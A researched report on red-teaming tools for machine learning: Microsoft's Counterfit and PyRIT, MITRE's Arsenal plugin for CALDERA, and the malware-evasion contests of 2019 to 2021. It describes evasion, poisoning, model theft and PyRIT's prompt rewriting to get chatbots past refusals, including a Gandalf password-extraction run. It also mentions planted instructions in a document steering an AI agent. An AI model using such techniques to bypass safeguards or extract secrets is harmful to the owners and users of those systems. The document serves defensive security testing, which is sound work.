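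Pearce added that many systems send a case to a human reviewer when the model's confidence is below 90%. This rule would stop a default HopSkipJump attack, which ends just past the decision boundary, where a two-class model scores the wrong class barely above 50%. A tester could write the target so that a wrong reading counts only if the model's confidence is above 90%, but the altered receipt would then probably need larger changes.

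Pearce's team also used Counterfit to get several language models to produce racist or rude text. Pearce warned that people could retrieve personal details from OpenAI's GPT-3, which was trained on text from the internet, because language models memorise some of their training text. Counterfit helped him work out what to send a model to get a particular output. Its ready-made text attacks mostly swapped words or letters to make a model give a wrong answer, so he probably had to supply much of the method himself.

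Pearce's examples are good evidence that Microsoft used the tool, but he named no products and didn't say how often the attacks worked or whether the developers fixed anything.

### Pearce's doubts

Pearce said that product teams received the reports well, but he found it "really difficult to show impact". A penetration tester who takes control of a company's network or copies a database of customers' personal details hardly needs to explain why it matters, but a model that labels a picture of a dog as a cat is less persuasive. Much of the team's work went into finding demonstrations that developers would take seriously, such as $10 of expense fraud, which is easier to understand than a mislabelled picture.

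Many organisations also had no list of the models they ran. A tester looking for weak computers can scan every address on the internal network or work from the company's inventory of machines. Counterfit could not find models in either way, because each model needed its own target code, so someone had to know that a model existed before anyone could test it.

The podcast's hosts asked for stories of Counterfit being used "in the wild", and Pearce replied, "I don't think so." He said other red teamers mostly heard about machine learning from companies trying to sell them security products. Many also avoided the subject because they expected difficult mathematics. Pearce assured them that researchers had already done the mathematics and that testers only had to get their data into the right format, which was the part Rehberger found hard.

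In the year the tool was released, Pearce also said that "we might've missed the mark completely". He was unsure whether criminals would attack machine learning at all, and he thought they were not yet paying it much attention.

When the hosts asked how Microsoft would keep criminals from using Counterfit, Pearce said he had no good answer. He hoped that if attacks increased, organisations would respond with better defences, and that if they didn't, little harm would follow. This assumes that organisations would notice an increase, but Pearce also said that many machine learning systems kept no security logs.

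### Outside Microsoft

Microsoft said at the launch that large companies, small businesses and government bodies had tested Counterfit on their own models, but it published no results. The only outsider it quoted was Rhode of Airbus, who welcomed the release but did not say Airbus had run the tool.

In December 2021 Microsoft wrote that organisations of all sizes had "heavily downloaded and explored" Counterfit, again without figures.

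Two detailed accounts from security companies in 2022 help show what practitioners did. In both, the attackers ran their attacks without Counterfit.

Will Schroeder, who wrote the SpecterOps series on disguised PowerShell scripts, called ART's HopSkipJump directly but still had to turn the measurements it altered back into a working script. He got the solution from Pearce and from the source code of a Counterfit branch named `mlsecevasion`. That code started with a list of harmless edits to a Windows program, such as adding a section or changing a timestamp, and used an algorithm to search for a combination that fooled the detector. Every result was a real program because the algorithm chose edits instead of altering the measurements.

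Schroeder applied the same idea to scripts:

1. Train a copy of the detector on its probability scores.
2. Use the copy to find out which features make a script look normal.
3. Write several blocks of harmless code that contain those features.
4. Let Optuna, a program for finding good settings, choose which blocks to add. For each combination, measure the original detector's score and the number of characters added.

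After 30 minutes, Optuna had found a script that the detector scored at 35%, below the 50% threshold for a disguised script. The script was 23% longer than before. It also fooled one of Schroeder's two other detectors. The attack used Optuna and Schroeder's own code. Schroeder had taken the idea from Counterfit and hoped to build a Counterfit module for it later.

The second account, *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Anley, 2022), comes from the security consultancy NCC Group. It reproduces several attacks from the research literature for an audience that includes security testers, and does not mention Counterfit, ART or TextAttack. For evasion, Anley used a program of about 15 lines that adds random noise to a picture and keeps the change if the model's confidence in the wrong class rises. It starts with noise in 5% of the pixels and halves that share whenever four attempts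 in a row fail. In about three minutes, this kind of search could make a standard image classifier 99% confident that a Bernese mountain dog was a golf cart. The picture became noisy, but a slower version that changed one pixel at a time caused a hamster to be classified as a burrito with much less visible damage.

NCC Group also built a membership inference attack on invented hospital records. Based on the results Anley lists, the attack classified about 82% of 16,000 records correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. In a poisoning attack, the company added photographs of people in flat tweed caps to the training data of a face recognition system. The system then admitted almost anyone in a flat cap.

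Anley doesn't mention Counterfit, but NCC Group's consultants may still have used it for clients. The paper was meant to show that even very simple methods work, and it notes that more efficient ones exist. But most of the weaknesses Anley describes from client work are ordinary ones that Counterfit would not have found, such as passwords in source code and unprotected servers on which data scientists run their experiments.

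Anley also shows that a model file can contain hidden code that runs as soon as someone loads it. This affects several formats, including the Keras format that Rehberger used for Husky AI. A tester who loads a stranger's model into Counterfit could therefore infect their own computer.

Apart from the contests, Rehberger's weekend experiment is the clearest account of someone outside Microsoft running Counterfit, and the target was Rehberger's own model. Consultants seldom publish their work for clients, so there may have been other uses with no public record.

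### The code repository

According to Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects, Counterfit's public repository dates from 27 April 2021 and its code last changed on 4 October 2023. On 17 March 2025 the repository had 842 stars, 138 forks (users' own copies of the code on GitHub) and 24 open issues, which are usually bug reports or requests.

By November 2026, Counterfit's star count had risen to 942, with 161 forks, according to the OECD's catalogue of AI tools. ART has about six times as many stars.

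GitHub stars measure attention more than use, since people can star a program without installing it. Forks are slightly better evidence, because people usually fork a project before changing its code, though many never change anything. Download counts would be more useful, but users got Counterfit by cloning its repository, and GitHub shows the number of clones only to people who help run a project. Outsiders therefore cannot check Microsoft's claim that Counterfit was heavily downloaded.

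Other signs of interest are no stronger. Ten public lists of recommended tools include Counterfit, and at least two of them list it under the security of generative AI or large language models, although Microsoft found it unsuitable for that purpose. The OECD invites users of its catalogue to describe how they have used each tool, but nobody has done so for Counterfit.

Microsoft has not formally retired Counterfit. Its guide still gives the version as 1.1.0 and does not direct readers to a newer tool. In June 2024, Microsoft Reactor demonstrated Counterfit live in an online training session for developers, *Assessing security risk in AI model using Microsoft Counterfit* (2024). Pearce had foreseen the maintenance problem in 2021, when he said that Counterfit would soon need a developer to maintain it day to day.

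### Why Microsoft built another tool

By the time changes to Counterfit stopped, Microsoft's red team was spending much of its time on generative AI models, which produce text, images or other content instead of choosing from a fixed set of classes. The team had started writing scripts for these systems in 2022, and it released them in February 2024 as PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool. Microsoft wrote that Counterfit was still useful for older kinds of machine learning but "did not meet our needs" for generative AI, and gave three main differences.

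The first was the range of failures. Testers of a classifier look mainly for security problems, such as a fraudulent payment that gets through. A chatbot can also insult a user, treat groups of people unfairly or invent facts without a security breach. The team had to look for both kinds of failure at once.

Generative systems are also less predictable. A classifier normally gives the same answer to the same photograph, so Counterfit checks its final altered image with a single query. A chatbot may refuse a request nine times and comply the tenth. If an attack has a chance $p$ of working on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it works at least once in $n$ attempts is

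$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If an attack works 5% of the time, a tester who tries it once will probably miss the problem, but one who tries it 50 times has a 92% chance of seeing it work at least once.

The third difference was the variety of products. A product might be a chat window in a browser or an assistant inside an existing application, and it might accept text, pictures, sound or video. Trying several attacks by hand, many times each, for each type of harm and each type of input took too long.

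### From altered numbers to conversations

Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024), in *PyRIT*, describe the parts of the new tool. Most have a counterpart in Counterfit.

| Purpose | Counterfit | PyRIT |
|---|---|---|
| Connect to the system | Target: returns a score for each class | Target: returns text, images or sound |
| Supply the starting material | Sample inputs, such as photographs | Prompts and templates |
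| Change the input | An algorithm alters numbers or words | Converters rewrite or encode a prompt; another model can write a new one |
| Judge the result | Has the predicted class changed? | A scorer assesses the reply |
| Run the attack | A library's search algorithm | An orchestrator, which can hold a conversation |
| Keep records | A count of queries, or a log | A database of every exchange |

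Words have no equivalent of the tiny pixel changes that HopSkipJump makes, but a chatbot that refuses a request may accept it in another language or as part of a story. PyRIT's converters can translate a prompt, write it in Morse code, place it inside a picture or have a language model rephrase it. Unlike HopSkipJump's altered photographs, the converted prompt doesn't have to resemble the original, because the attacker is the user and there may be nobody else to deceive.

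Numerical methods still have a small role in PyRIT, which includes Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack that uses a model's gradients to choose a string of characters to add to a prompt.

Judging whether an attack worked is harder in PyRIT than in Counterfit. Counterfit compares two labels, but a chatbot's reply has no label, so a person or a program has to read it. A PyRIT scorer can be a simple rule, a classifier or another language model, and it can return true or false, a score on a scale or a category. Scorers also make mistakes. If a red team collects 5,000 replies, of which 20 are harmful, a scorer that catches all 20 but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones will flag about 50 harmless replies, and a person will have to separate them from the harmful ones.

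A conversation with the target works like this:

1. The tester describes a goal in plain English.
2. A language model acting as the attacker writes a message.
3. Converters change the message, if the tester has chosen any.
4. The target replies.
5. A scorer decides whether the attack has reached its goal.
6. If it has not, the attacking model reads the reply and writes another message.

Lopez Munoz and colleagues tested PyRIT on Gandalf, an online game in which players try to make a chatbot reveal a password. The game has ten levels, each with stronger defences. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the attacker, PyRIT obtained the passwords for the first four. On the first level, the attacker pretended to be an ally in danger and asked for the secret word with spaces between its letters. The chatbot spelled it out, and the scorer recognised the spaced letters as a password, which a search for the unbroken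 word would have missed.

Gandalf's chatbot did not retain earlier messages, so only the attacker could learn from the exchange. This made the experiment closer to Counterfit's repeated queries than to a real conversation. The experiment also covered only the four easiest levels.

Microsoft gave a more practical example from its own work. While testing one of its Copilot assistants, its red team chose a type of harm, generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored the replies, all within hours. Microsoft estimated that this would otherwise have taken weeks, but did not report how many replies were harmful.

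PyRIT inherited several ideas from Counterfit. Both began as scripts that the red team wrote for its own work, and both let a tester describe a system once and then run many published attacks against it. Siva Kumar, who wrote the Counterfit announcement with Pearce, also contributed to PyRIT. Microsoft initially released PyRIT as a Python library, without Counterfit's Metasploit-style terminal.

Microsoft could perhaps have extended Counterfit instead of building PyRIT, but the additions would have amounted to much of PyRIT. A tester could write a `predict` function that sends a prompt to a chatbot and sorts the reply into "refused" or "complied", then let TextAttack swap words until the label changes. Pearce's work on offensive text had already pushed the tool in this direction. Microsoft would still have had to add a scorer inside the function, a way to repeat each prompt, and a way for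 the attack to continue a conversation.

### PyRIT in 2026

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's red team, presents eight lessons with case studies from the team's operations, and gives far more detail than Pearce's short examples do about Counterfit. The paper describes AI red teaming as imitating real attacks on complete systems, which goes beyond testing the safety of the model alone. It acknowledges that many people doubt how well current red teaming works. According to Rubinlake's *PyRIT*, a profile of the tool, the red team reported that PyRIT helped it find weaknesses faster and cover more types of risk.

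PyRIT has attracted more attention than Counterfit. It had 1,500 stars by July 2024, less than five months after its release, and about 4,500 in autumn 2026, according to Rubinlake. Rubinlake also counts about 80,000 downloads in the 30 days to 30 September 2026. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the number of users is probably much smaller.

There is also better evidence that other products use PyRIT and that outsiders have tested it. In November 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced new features for an AI Red Teaming Agent that runs on PyRIT and offers more than 20 attack strategies to customers of Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) reported hands-on tests of how well PyRIT could attack AI agents and where it fell short.

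Microsoft released version 1.0 of PyRIT in July 2026. Microsoft's current guide, *PyRIT*, describes version 1.2.1, which has a command-line scanner and a graphical interface as well as the Python library, so testers can again work from a terminal. PyRIT can also control a web browser to test a complete application through the same pages a customer would use.

Companies still use classifiers, and other tools now offer attacks on them. In July 2026 Dreadnode's *Traditional-ML red teaming suite* (2026) introduced more than 20 attacks on models that classify text, images or tables. At least five of them, including the extraction attacks Copycat and Knockoff, were already in Counterfit 1.1.

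## Arsenal and Almanac: the ATLAS plugins for CALDERA

Between Counterfit's last large update and the release of PyRIT, Microsoft and MITRE tried to make Counterfit part of CALDERA, which many security teams already used. CALDERA is MITRE's software for adversary emulation, or replaying attackers' known behaviour. Microsoft and MITRE announced the resulting plugin, Arsenal, on 2 March 2023 (MITRE, 2023). A companion plugin, Almanac, came out at about the same time.

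OpenAI had released ChatGPT three months earlier, but Arsenal dealt with image classifiers and model files, not chatbots. It therefore belongs with the work of 2019 to 2022, which it more or less concluded.

### How CALDERA works

CALDERA has a central server, which testers operate through a web page, and small programs called agents, which run on the machines under test. Each agent contacts the server at intervals, collects its instructions, runs them and sends back the output. In an exercise, the tester can install the agent directly, whereas a real attacker would first have to get such a program onto the machine, for instance by phishing.

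According to MITRE's *Learning the terminology*, an ability is a single action that implements one ATT&CK technique, such as searching a disk for files. It lists the command to run and the operating systems it works on. An adversary profile is a group of abilities, and an operation runs a profile on a group of agents. Testers also choose a planner, which decides the order in which the abilities run. One planner follows the order in the profile, and another runs all the abilities at once.

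Abilities pass information to each other as facts. Suppose one ability searches a laptop for spreadsheets and finds `/home/ana/salaries.xlsx`. CALDERA saves this path as a fact. The next ability is a copy command with a blank for the path, which CALDERA fills in, so whoever wrote the profile didn't need to know the path in advance. CALDERA runs an ability only when it has every fact the ability requires, so if the search finds nothing, the copy command doesn't run.

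*Bounty Hunter* (2025), a paper on automating such exercises, reports that CALDERA's library has over 1,700 actions for use after a break-in and describes CALDERA as the most suitable emulation platform for practical use. The library was based on ATT&CK, so MITRE needed plugins to add the techniques in ATLAS.

### What each plugin added

Almanac adds the ATLAS matrix to CALDERA's interface. It generates "adversary layers", which MITRE's *ARSENAL* describes as sequences of operations based on ATLAS techniques. CALDERA already had a plugin, Compass, for displaying ATT&CK. In ATT&CK's own tools, a layer marks selected techniques on the matrix, so a tester can show a manager which ones an exercise covered. MITRE now also offers the ATLAS Navigator, a separate web application for viewing and annotating the matrix.

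The attacks themselves are in Arsenal, which turns ATLAS techniques into abilities that an agent can run. MITRE's documentation lists ten:

| Purpose | Abilities |
|---|---|
| Explore the network | 4 |
| Find TensorFlow model files | 2 |
| Run an image classifier on pictures found on the machine | 1 |
| Find models on a TorchServe server | 1 |
| Get access to those models | 1 |
| Attack a model with Counterfit | 1 |

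Arsenal's code repository also lists abilities that look for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models, and install the necessary software. Even with these additions, Arsenal was tiny compared with CALDERA's library, and only one ability was designed to fool or copy a model. The announcement acknowledged that the number of profiles was limited and promised more as researchers documented new attacks.

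### Tensormancer and ML Model Thief

Arsenal came with three ready-made profiles. MITRE's *Autonomous Adversary Profiles* describes one of them, Tensormancer, as a demonstration of what an attacker could do with TensorFlow. The profile has 11 steps. It creates a folder for stolen files, looks for GPUs and copies any TensorFlow checkpoints (saved versions of a model) into the folder. It then installs Python and TensorFlow on the victim's machine, runs an image classifier on the pictures it finds there, compresses the folder and sends it to the CALDERA server.

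In Tensormancer, the attacker uses the classifier as a tool. An intruder who finds 50,000 photographs on a company's server might use a classifier to pick out scans of passports. Landers and Pearce had described similar uses of machine learning in their 2019 talk. But installing TensorFlow requires a large download, which an alert defender could notice.

The search for GPUs doesn't require the victim to have a model. MITRE's *Arsenal* guide to setting up a victim machine notes that an attacker may want the victim's computing hardware or data.

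ML Model Thief is simpler. It searches for files with any of eight common model file extensions, copies them into a new folder, compresses the folder and sends it to the server. This is theft of the model file, not extraction, because the attacker doesn't query the model. Microsoft's red team had done much the same by hand in its Azure exercise.

None of the five steps is among the ten abilities in Arsenal's documentation. They apparently come from Stockpile, CALDERA's general store of abilities, which Arsenal's profiles also use. If so, the only part of ML Model Thief that is specific to machine learning is the list of file endings:

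`.mar`, `.pth`, `.pt`, `.onnx`, `.pkl`, `.tflite`, `.pb`, `.hdf5`

A literal search for the endings on this list would miss `huskymodel.h5`, the file that held Rehberger's Husky AI model, and anything saved as `.safetensors`, now a very common format for sharing models. Some of the files it finds might not be models, because Python programs save all kinds of data as `.pkl` files. A tester can correct these problems only by knowing which formats the client uses.

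ML Model Thief copies real files, so a test on a client's network leaves the client's models on the CALDERA server. MITRE's *Caldera* guide warns that the server has only basic security features and should not be exposed to the internet. In February 2025 the CALDERA team urged users to install a patch for a security flaw, especially if their servers were publicly accessible.

### ML Model Evader on a practice network

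The third profile, ML Model Evader, uses Counterfit. MITRE recommends running it on ML-Vulhub, a set of deliberately vulnerable practice systems. ML-Vulhub runs in Docker, a program that lets one computer run several isolated systems. Arsenal's practice setup also includes TorchServe, which lets other programs query trained models over a network, and MinIO, which can imitate a company's online file storage.

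The profile has seven steps:

| Step | What happens | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check for Counterfit and install it if it is missing | Setup |
| 2 | List the machine's network addresses | Network discovery |
| 3 | List the ports on which the machine accepts connections | Network discovery |
| 4 | Find other machines that are switched on and scan their ports | Network discovery |
| 5 | Look for TorchServe and list its models | Network discovery |
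| 6 | Work out the address for querying each model | Setup |
| 7 | Build a Counterfit target for each model and attack it | Attack on a model |

Step 2 also shows how large a network the agent can scan. An address such as 172.18.0.5/24 belongs to a range of $2^{32-24} = 256$ addresses, while 172.18.0.5/16 belongs to a range of $2^{32-16} = 65{,}536$. A practice network may have only a few machines, but on a large company's network step 4 can take much longer and give defenders more chances to notice it.

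Steps 5 and 6 depend on how TorchServe works. PyTorch's *TorchServe REST API* explains that the program starts two web services on the same machine, by default on port 8080 for getting predictions and port 8081 for managing models. If the agent finds a server at 172.18.0.4 and learns from the management service that it has a model called "animals", images for that model go to `http://172.18.0.4:8080/predictions/animals`.

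CALDERA saves this address as a fact for step 7. In simplified form, the last ability contains a command like this:

```
python attack.py --endpoint #{target.model_server.prediction_endpoint}
```

CALDERA replaces the part in braces before the command runs:

```
python attack.py --endpoint http://172.18.0.4:8080/predictions/animals
```

The script then creates a Counterfit target for the model and runs an attack against it. The profile therefore links a port scan to an attack on a classifier without anyone copying an address by hand.

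MITRE lists three attacks for this step and calls them all "black-box optimizers". Two of them, HopSkipJump and the older Boundary attack, are evasion methods that use only the model's predicted labels. HopSkipJump, which Rehberger used on the rabbit photograph, needs fewer queries, so the Boundary attack adds little for a tester who already has HopSkipJump.

The remaining attack, `copycat-cnn`, is an extraction method. It produces a second model instead of an altered picture, so it doesn't evade anything, despite the profile's name. A tester might use the copy to prepare an evasion attack, as Pearce and Landers did with the spam filter, but the profile has no step for this. The copy will learn almost nothing unless Arsenal or the tester raises Counterfit 1.1's default of one query.

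### How much machine learning the user still needs

The announcement promised that security practitioners could emulate these attacks "without having a deep background in ML". This is largely true on the practice network. Rehberger had to write and debug a Counterfit target by hand, whereas Arsenal generates the target automatically. A tester who has never trained a model can launch an attack on one by following the instructions.

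The user still makes some decisions. In step 7, the user chooses which models to attack and which images to use. On Example-01, one of the two ML-Vulhub environments that MITRE recommends for the profile, the user has to add this step to the CALDERA operation by hand, select one of the models found, and repeat the process for each additional model.

The tester needs to know something about the model to choose images. Suppose step 5 finds a model called "v3_final" that sorts X-rays. The tester would learn almost nothing about it from a photograph of a rabbit. They need real X-rays, a rough idea of which mistake would matter to the hospital and a way to judge whether a doctor would notice the alteration. As in Counterfit, the tester also has to work out why an attack failed.

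The larger problem is that many models don't run on TorchServe. A company might use another server program, rent a model from Amazon or put one inside a phone app. Arsenal's abilities for finding and accessing models work only with TorchServe. Against anything else, step 5 would find no models, CALDERA would have no address to put into the final command, and the operation would end without sending any images to a model. An inexperienced tester might mistake this for evidence that the client is secure.

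To attack such a model, the tester would have to write new abilities or supply the address by hand and change the code that queries it. This is the same kind of work as writing a Counterfit target, and the tester would also have to learn CALDERA's file formats.

Even some TorchServe models would be out of reach. By default, TorchServe accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, so an agent scanning from elsewhere on the network would find it only if the owner had configured it to accept outside requests. According to PyTorch, owners can also write their own code for handling requests. If a model requires a patient's age along with the X-ray, a script that sends only a picture will probably fail.

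Arsenal also supports a narrower range of inputs than Counterfit. The attacks in ML Model Evader work on images, while Counterfit also includes attacks on text and tabular data. A bank testing a fraud detector would find no suitable profile in Arsenal.

Users of later tools still needed to understand attacks and settings. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) similarly criticizes PyRIT for requiring users to know which attacks suit a target and how to configure and combine the converters that rewrite prompts.

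### The case for combining intrusion with attacks on models

MITRE built Arsenal into CALDERA because models are usually part of larger systems, and it expected real attackers to use ordinary intrusion methods alongside attacks on the model. Clancy, by then head of MITRE Labs, said that other automated tools were better suited to studying specific weaknesses in a model than to the threats it would face inside a company's network.

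*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends the same approach for newer systems. A red team might plant a document with hidden instructions that get an AI agent to query a database when it reads them. The team would take these steps from ATLAS and use ATT&CK for the surrounding steps, such as using a stolen password or sending data out of the network.

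Microsoft's Azure exercise is good evidence for combining the two, because the team needed an account before it could do anything to the model. The evidence from malicious attackers is weaker. In the early ATLAS case studies, the people who seem to have meant harm sent abuse to a public chatbot, uploaded altered ransomware to a shared site, and fed video of animated photographs into a face recognition check in place of the phone camera's picture. Apparently none of them had to break into the victim's network. CALDERA starts with an agent already running on a machine, so it is a poor fit for these attacks.

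Arsenal's separate profiles for theft and evasion also make the combination less realistic. An intruder who can copy the model file has no reason to send thousands of queries to the live model. They can more easily find a misleading image on their own computer and send only that image, as Microsoft's team did. ML Model Thief stops after stealing the file, and ML Model Evader attacks the live model without looking for the file. A user could put both sets of abilities in one profile, but the attack step would still query the server instead of loading the stolen file.

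An attack that is easy to detect can be more useful to a defender, though, than a stealthy one. With HopSkipJump's usual settings, ML Model Evader would send a model about 24,700 queries, many of them nearly identical images. If the security team sees the port scan but not the queries, it learns that nobody is monitoring the model. It can then add logging and run the same operation again to check that the logging works. Being repeatable is CALDERA's main advantage over an attack that an expert carries out by hand.

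### Upkeep since 2023

MITRE and Microsoft planned to keep adding techniques and profiles, but work on Arsenal's public code lasted about five months. According to Ecosyste.ms, MITRE created the repository on the day of the announcement, and the code last changed on 7 August 2023. In November 2024 the repository had 85 stars and eight forks. Counterfit has more than ten times as many stars, and CALDERA has about 7,200.

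CALDERA does not include Arsenal by default. Its guide lists Arsenal among the plugins that are ready to use but that the CALDERA team does not maintain. The separate ATLAS team built Arsenal, so this listing alone doesn't show that MITRE abandoned it. The lack of code changes is better evidence of abandonment.

MITRE wrote the Arsenal plugin for Ubuntu 18.04 or 20.04 and Python 3.7 or later. CALDERA now requires Python 3.10 or later and has a new web interface, so anyone installing Arsenal today may have to use an older version of CALDERA or repair the plugin.

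According to the security consultancy Kroll (2024), TorchServe also adopted safer default authentication settings in version 0.11.1, released on 18 July 2024, almost a year after Arsenal's last code change. TorchServe now requires a token, a kind of password, with each request unless the owner turns this off. MITRE's instructions for ML Model Evader include no step for getting a token, so the profile would probably fail against an up-to-date server with default settings.

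Amazon and Meta, which ran TorchServe together, no longer maintain it and plan no further security patches. According to Ecosyste.ms, its repository had been archived (made read-only) by August 2025. Fewer companies are therefore likely to choose TorchServe for new models, but those still running old versions have more reason to test them, and Arsenal might still be useful for that.

No outside organisation appears to have published an account of using Arsenal. A photograph with the announcement shows two MITRE employees, Christina Liaghati and Tabitha Colter, testing it in MITRE's AI red-teaming lab. Other teams may have used it privately, since companies seldom publish the results of security exercises. But without such accounts, there is no evidence that anyone has used Arsenal to find a weakness in a working system, or that people without machine learning experience have managed to use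 it on one.

CALDERA itself is still active. It entered the Apache Software Foundation's incubator, a trial stage for new open-source projects, on 19 December 2025, according to the foundation's *Caldera Project Incubation Status* page. In *Ready for the Next 250 Years* (2026), MITRE says it will stay involved in CALDERA's development and hopes the move will bring in more contributors.

MITRE is also preparing new CALDERA plugins for attacks on AI. Cunningham and Dotter describe code that emulates prompt injection against a company's chatbot and lets the tester choose which language model the chatbot uses. In May 2026, MITRE planned to release the code publicly and later connect it to CALDERA.

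## The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition, 2019 to 2022

The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC) left a much better public record than Arsenal or Counterfit because its organisers published results and expected winners to explain their methods. In the first three years, contestants received malicious Windows programs and altered them until machine learning models classified them as harmless.

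In 2018, Hyrum Anderson of the security company Endgame suggested the contest to Zoltan Balazs of MRG Effitas, which tests antivirus products. By 2020, Anderson had moved to Microsoft and Balazs to the security company CUJO AI, and their new employers backed the later rounds.

### 2019: three open models

The first contest opened on 9 August 2019 at the AI Village, according to GlobeNewswire's *Endgame, MRG Effitas and VMRay Partner on Machine Learning Static Evasion Contest* (2019). VMRay, one of the contest's partners, makes sandboxes, which are isolated machines for running suspicious programs safely.

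According to Endgame's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, contestants received 50 malicious programs and white-box access to three models, including their code and parameters. Two of the models, MalConv and a variant of it, were neural networks that read a program's raw bytes. Demetrio and Biggio later attacked MalConv with secml-malware. The third model, named after EMBER, a public dataset of Windows programs, used decision trees and features such as a program's size, the libraries it used and the text inside it.

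A contestant scored a point each time an altered program fooled a model, provided the program still behaved as before:

$$S=\sum_{i=1}^{50}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\left[f_j(x_i')=\text{harmless}\right]\cdot\mathbf{1}\left[B(x_i')=B(x_i)\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is an original program and $x_i'$ the altered one, $f_j$ is one of the $m$ models, and $B$ is what a program does when it runs. Each $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. With three models, the maximum was 150.

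Malware is harder to alter than a photograph because changing one byte can stop a program from running. VMRay's sandbox ran each submission and compared the traces it left, such as new files, with those left by the original malware.

The sandbox checks caused most of the organisers' trouble. MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest* describes three weeks of repairs. During that time, the system rejected working programs, accepted broken ones and led some contestants to believe they had a perfect score. ESET's *Evading machine learning detection in a cyber-secure world* reported 133 points for Jakub Debski, the company's chief product officer, but noted that the score might change.

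About 70 people registered, and 11 fooled at least one model. William Fleshman won by reaching 150 points on 28 August, a few hours before another contestant did the same. A team from the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil also reached 150. The team wrote on its blog, SECRET (2020), that it came second, but in later slides it called the result a draw for first place.

Contestants mostly added data to the end of a program, inserted sections copied from harmless programs, or compressed the program inside a wrapper that unpacked it when it ran. The Paraná team hid each malicious program inside a new program with an ordinary structure, then added data from harmless Windows files.

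Endgame warned that none of the three models was good enough for a product. It had set their thresholds so that they detected all 50 original programs, which caused many false alarms. Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow Security*, tested the models on 448 programs from a clean copy of Windows. MalConv labelled 71% of them malicious, its variant 88%, and the EMBER model none. The two neural networks could still be hard to fool, because an attacker had to make a program look more innocent than most of these Windows programs.

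### 2020: a defender round and a scoring bug

Microsoft (2020) announced a second contest with two stages. From June to July, defenders could submit their own models. From August to September, attackers could send programs to those models but saw only hard labels. If two attackers tied, the one with fewer queries won.

A defence had to classify a program within five seconds, miss fewer than 10% of malicious programs and wrongly flag fewer than 1% of harmless ones. Only two entries qualified. Balazs thought the organisers were lucky to get even two, since they were asking people to build something that companies sell. The organisers added an EMBER model, so attackers again had three targets and could score at most 150 points.

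According to CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020), about 60 people registered and five fooled a model with a program that still worked. The organisers first declared Ryan Reeves the winner. When Balazs read Reeves's explanation, he realised that for the last five days the system had accepted every altered program as valid, even if it crashed. Balazs had introduced the bug while fixing another one. The corrected results put the Paraná team first.

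Johann Rehberger, who later attacked Husky AI with Counterfit, came second. Rehberger added to each program a home-made digital signature filled with reassuring words such as "Microsoft" and "Defender". Embrace The Red's *Participating in the Microsoft Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition* gives Rehberger's score before the correction as 84. The final table in *No Need to Teach New Tricks to Old Malware* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2020) gives the runner-up 47. If the bug explains the whole difference, more than two-fifths of Rehberger's apparent successes were programs that no longer worked properly.

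| Place | Points | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Federal University of Paraná | 150 | 741 |
| 2. Rehberger | 47 | 162 |
| 3. | 44 | 150 |
| 4. | 1 | 78 |

The contest seems to have counted one query each time one model checked one program. The 741 queries would then be 247 uploads to all three models, or about five for each of the 50 programs. Ceschin and colleagues point out that five attempts might not trigger an alarm in a real network. But the count leaves out their preparation. They had their own sandbox, where they could test altered programs and run the 2019 models without using queries.

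They also knew two of the three targets. Their 2019 method fooled the EMBER model straight away. The second model was their own entry, which gave heavy weight to the library functions that a program listed. It classified the Windows calculator as harmless with complete confidence, so they built a wrapper that listed the same functions as the calculator. The third model already missed some of their programs. Since the programs differed only in their hidden contents, they guessed that the model was detecting those contents and disguised them with a simple encoding.

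### PEberus and the cost of a strict defence

The third model, PEberus from the Technical University of Braunschweig, won the defender round. Attackers evaded it 65 times, compared with 165 times for the Paraná model and 270 for EMBER. *Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) reports evasion rates of 23%, 58% and 94%.

PEberus combined several defences. It looked for differences between what a detector reads in a file and what Windows runs, such as spare data that an attacker might have added only to mislead a model. It used several kinds of classifier, so that a trick that worked on one might fail on the others. It also had a "stateful" defence, which stored earlier submissions so that it could recognise a slightly altered version of a program it had already caught.

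Before the contest, the Paraná team tested its model on 594 altered programs from 2019, and the model caught 89% of them. New attackers then evaded it 165 times, so the earlier test poorly predicted how the model would do against new attacks.

Ceschin and colleagues added the 594 programs to the model's training data. The retrained model detected all of their own 2020 attacks, but it also labelled 79% of harmless Windows programs malicious. The altered programs had so much in common with harmless ones that the model could no longer tell them apart.

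The team also reports that letting the model label a program harmless only if it was at least 80% confident cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.1%. This is puzzling, because a stricter test for harmless programs cannot reduce the number wrongly flagged as malicious. The 8.5% may instead have counted malicious programs that the model let through.

### 2021: six malware models

The third contest ran from 6 August to 17 September 2021. Six defences qualified, which raised the maximum score for attackers to 300. The rules now banned the Paraná team's earlier approach of saving the hidden program to disk before running it, so the team unpacked it in memory instead.

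For the first time, nobody got a perfect score. *All You Need to Know to Win a Cybersecurity Adversarial Machine Learning* (Ceschin and Botacin, 2021) contains the table. Ceschin and Botacin's team won both the attacker and the defender rounds.

| Attacker | Points | Queries | Queries per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. secret (Paraná) | 196 | 600 | 3 |
| 2. amsqr (Alejandro Mosquera) | 167 | 3,004 | 18 |
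| 3. rwchsfde | 114 | 55,701 | 489 |
| 4. vftuemab | 113 | 3,772 | 33 |
| 5. qjykdxju | 97 | 3,302 | 34 |
| 6. nomnomnom | 86 | 14,981 | 174 |

Mosquera also came second in both rounds. Defenders had an advantage as attackers because one of the six targets was their own model. Balazs had therefore advised future contestants to enter both rounds.

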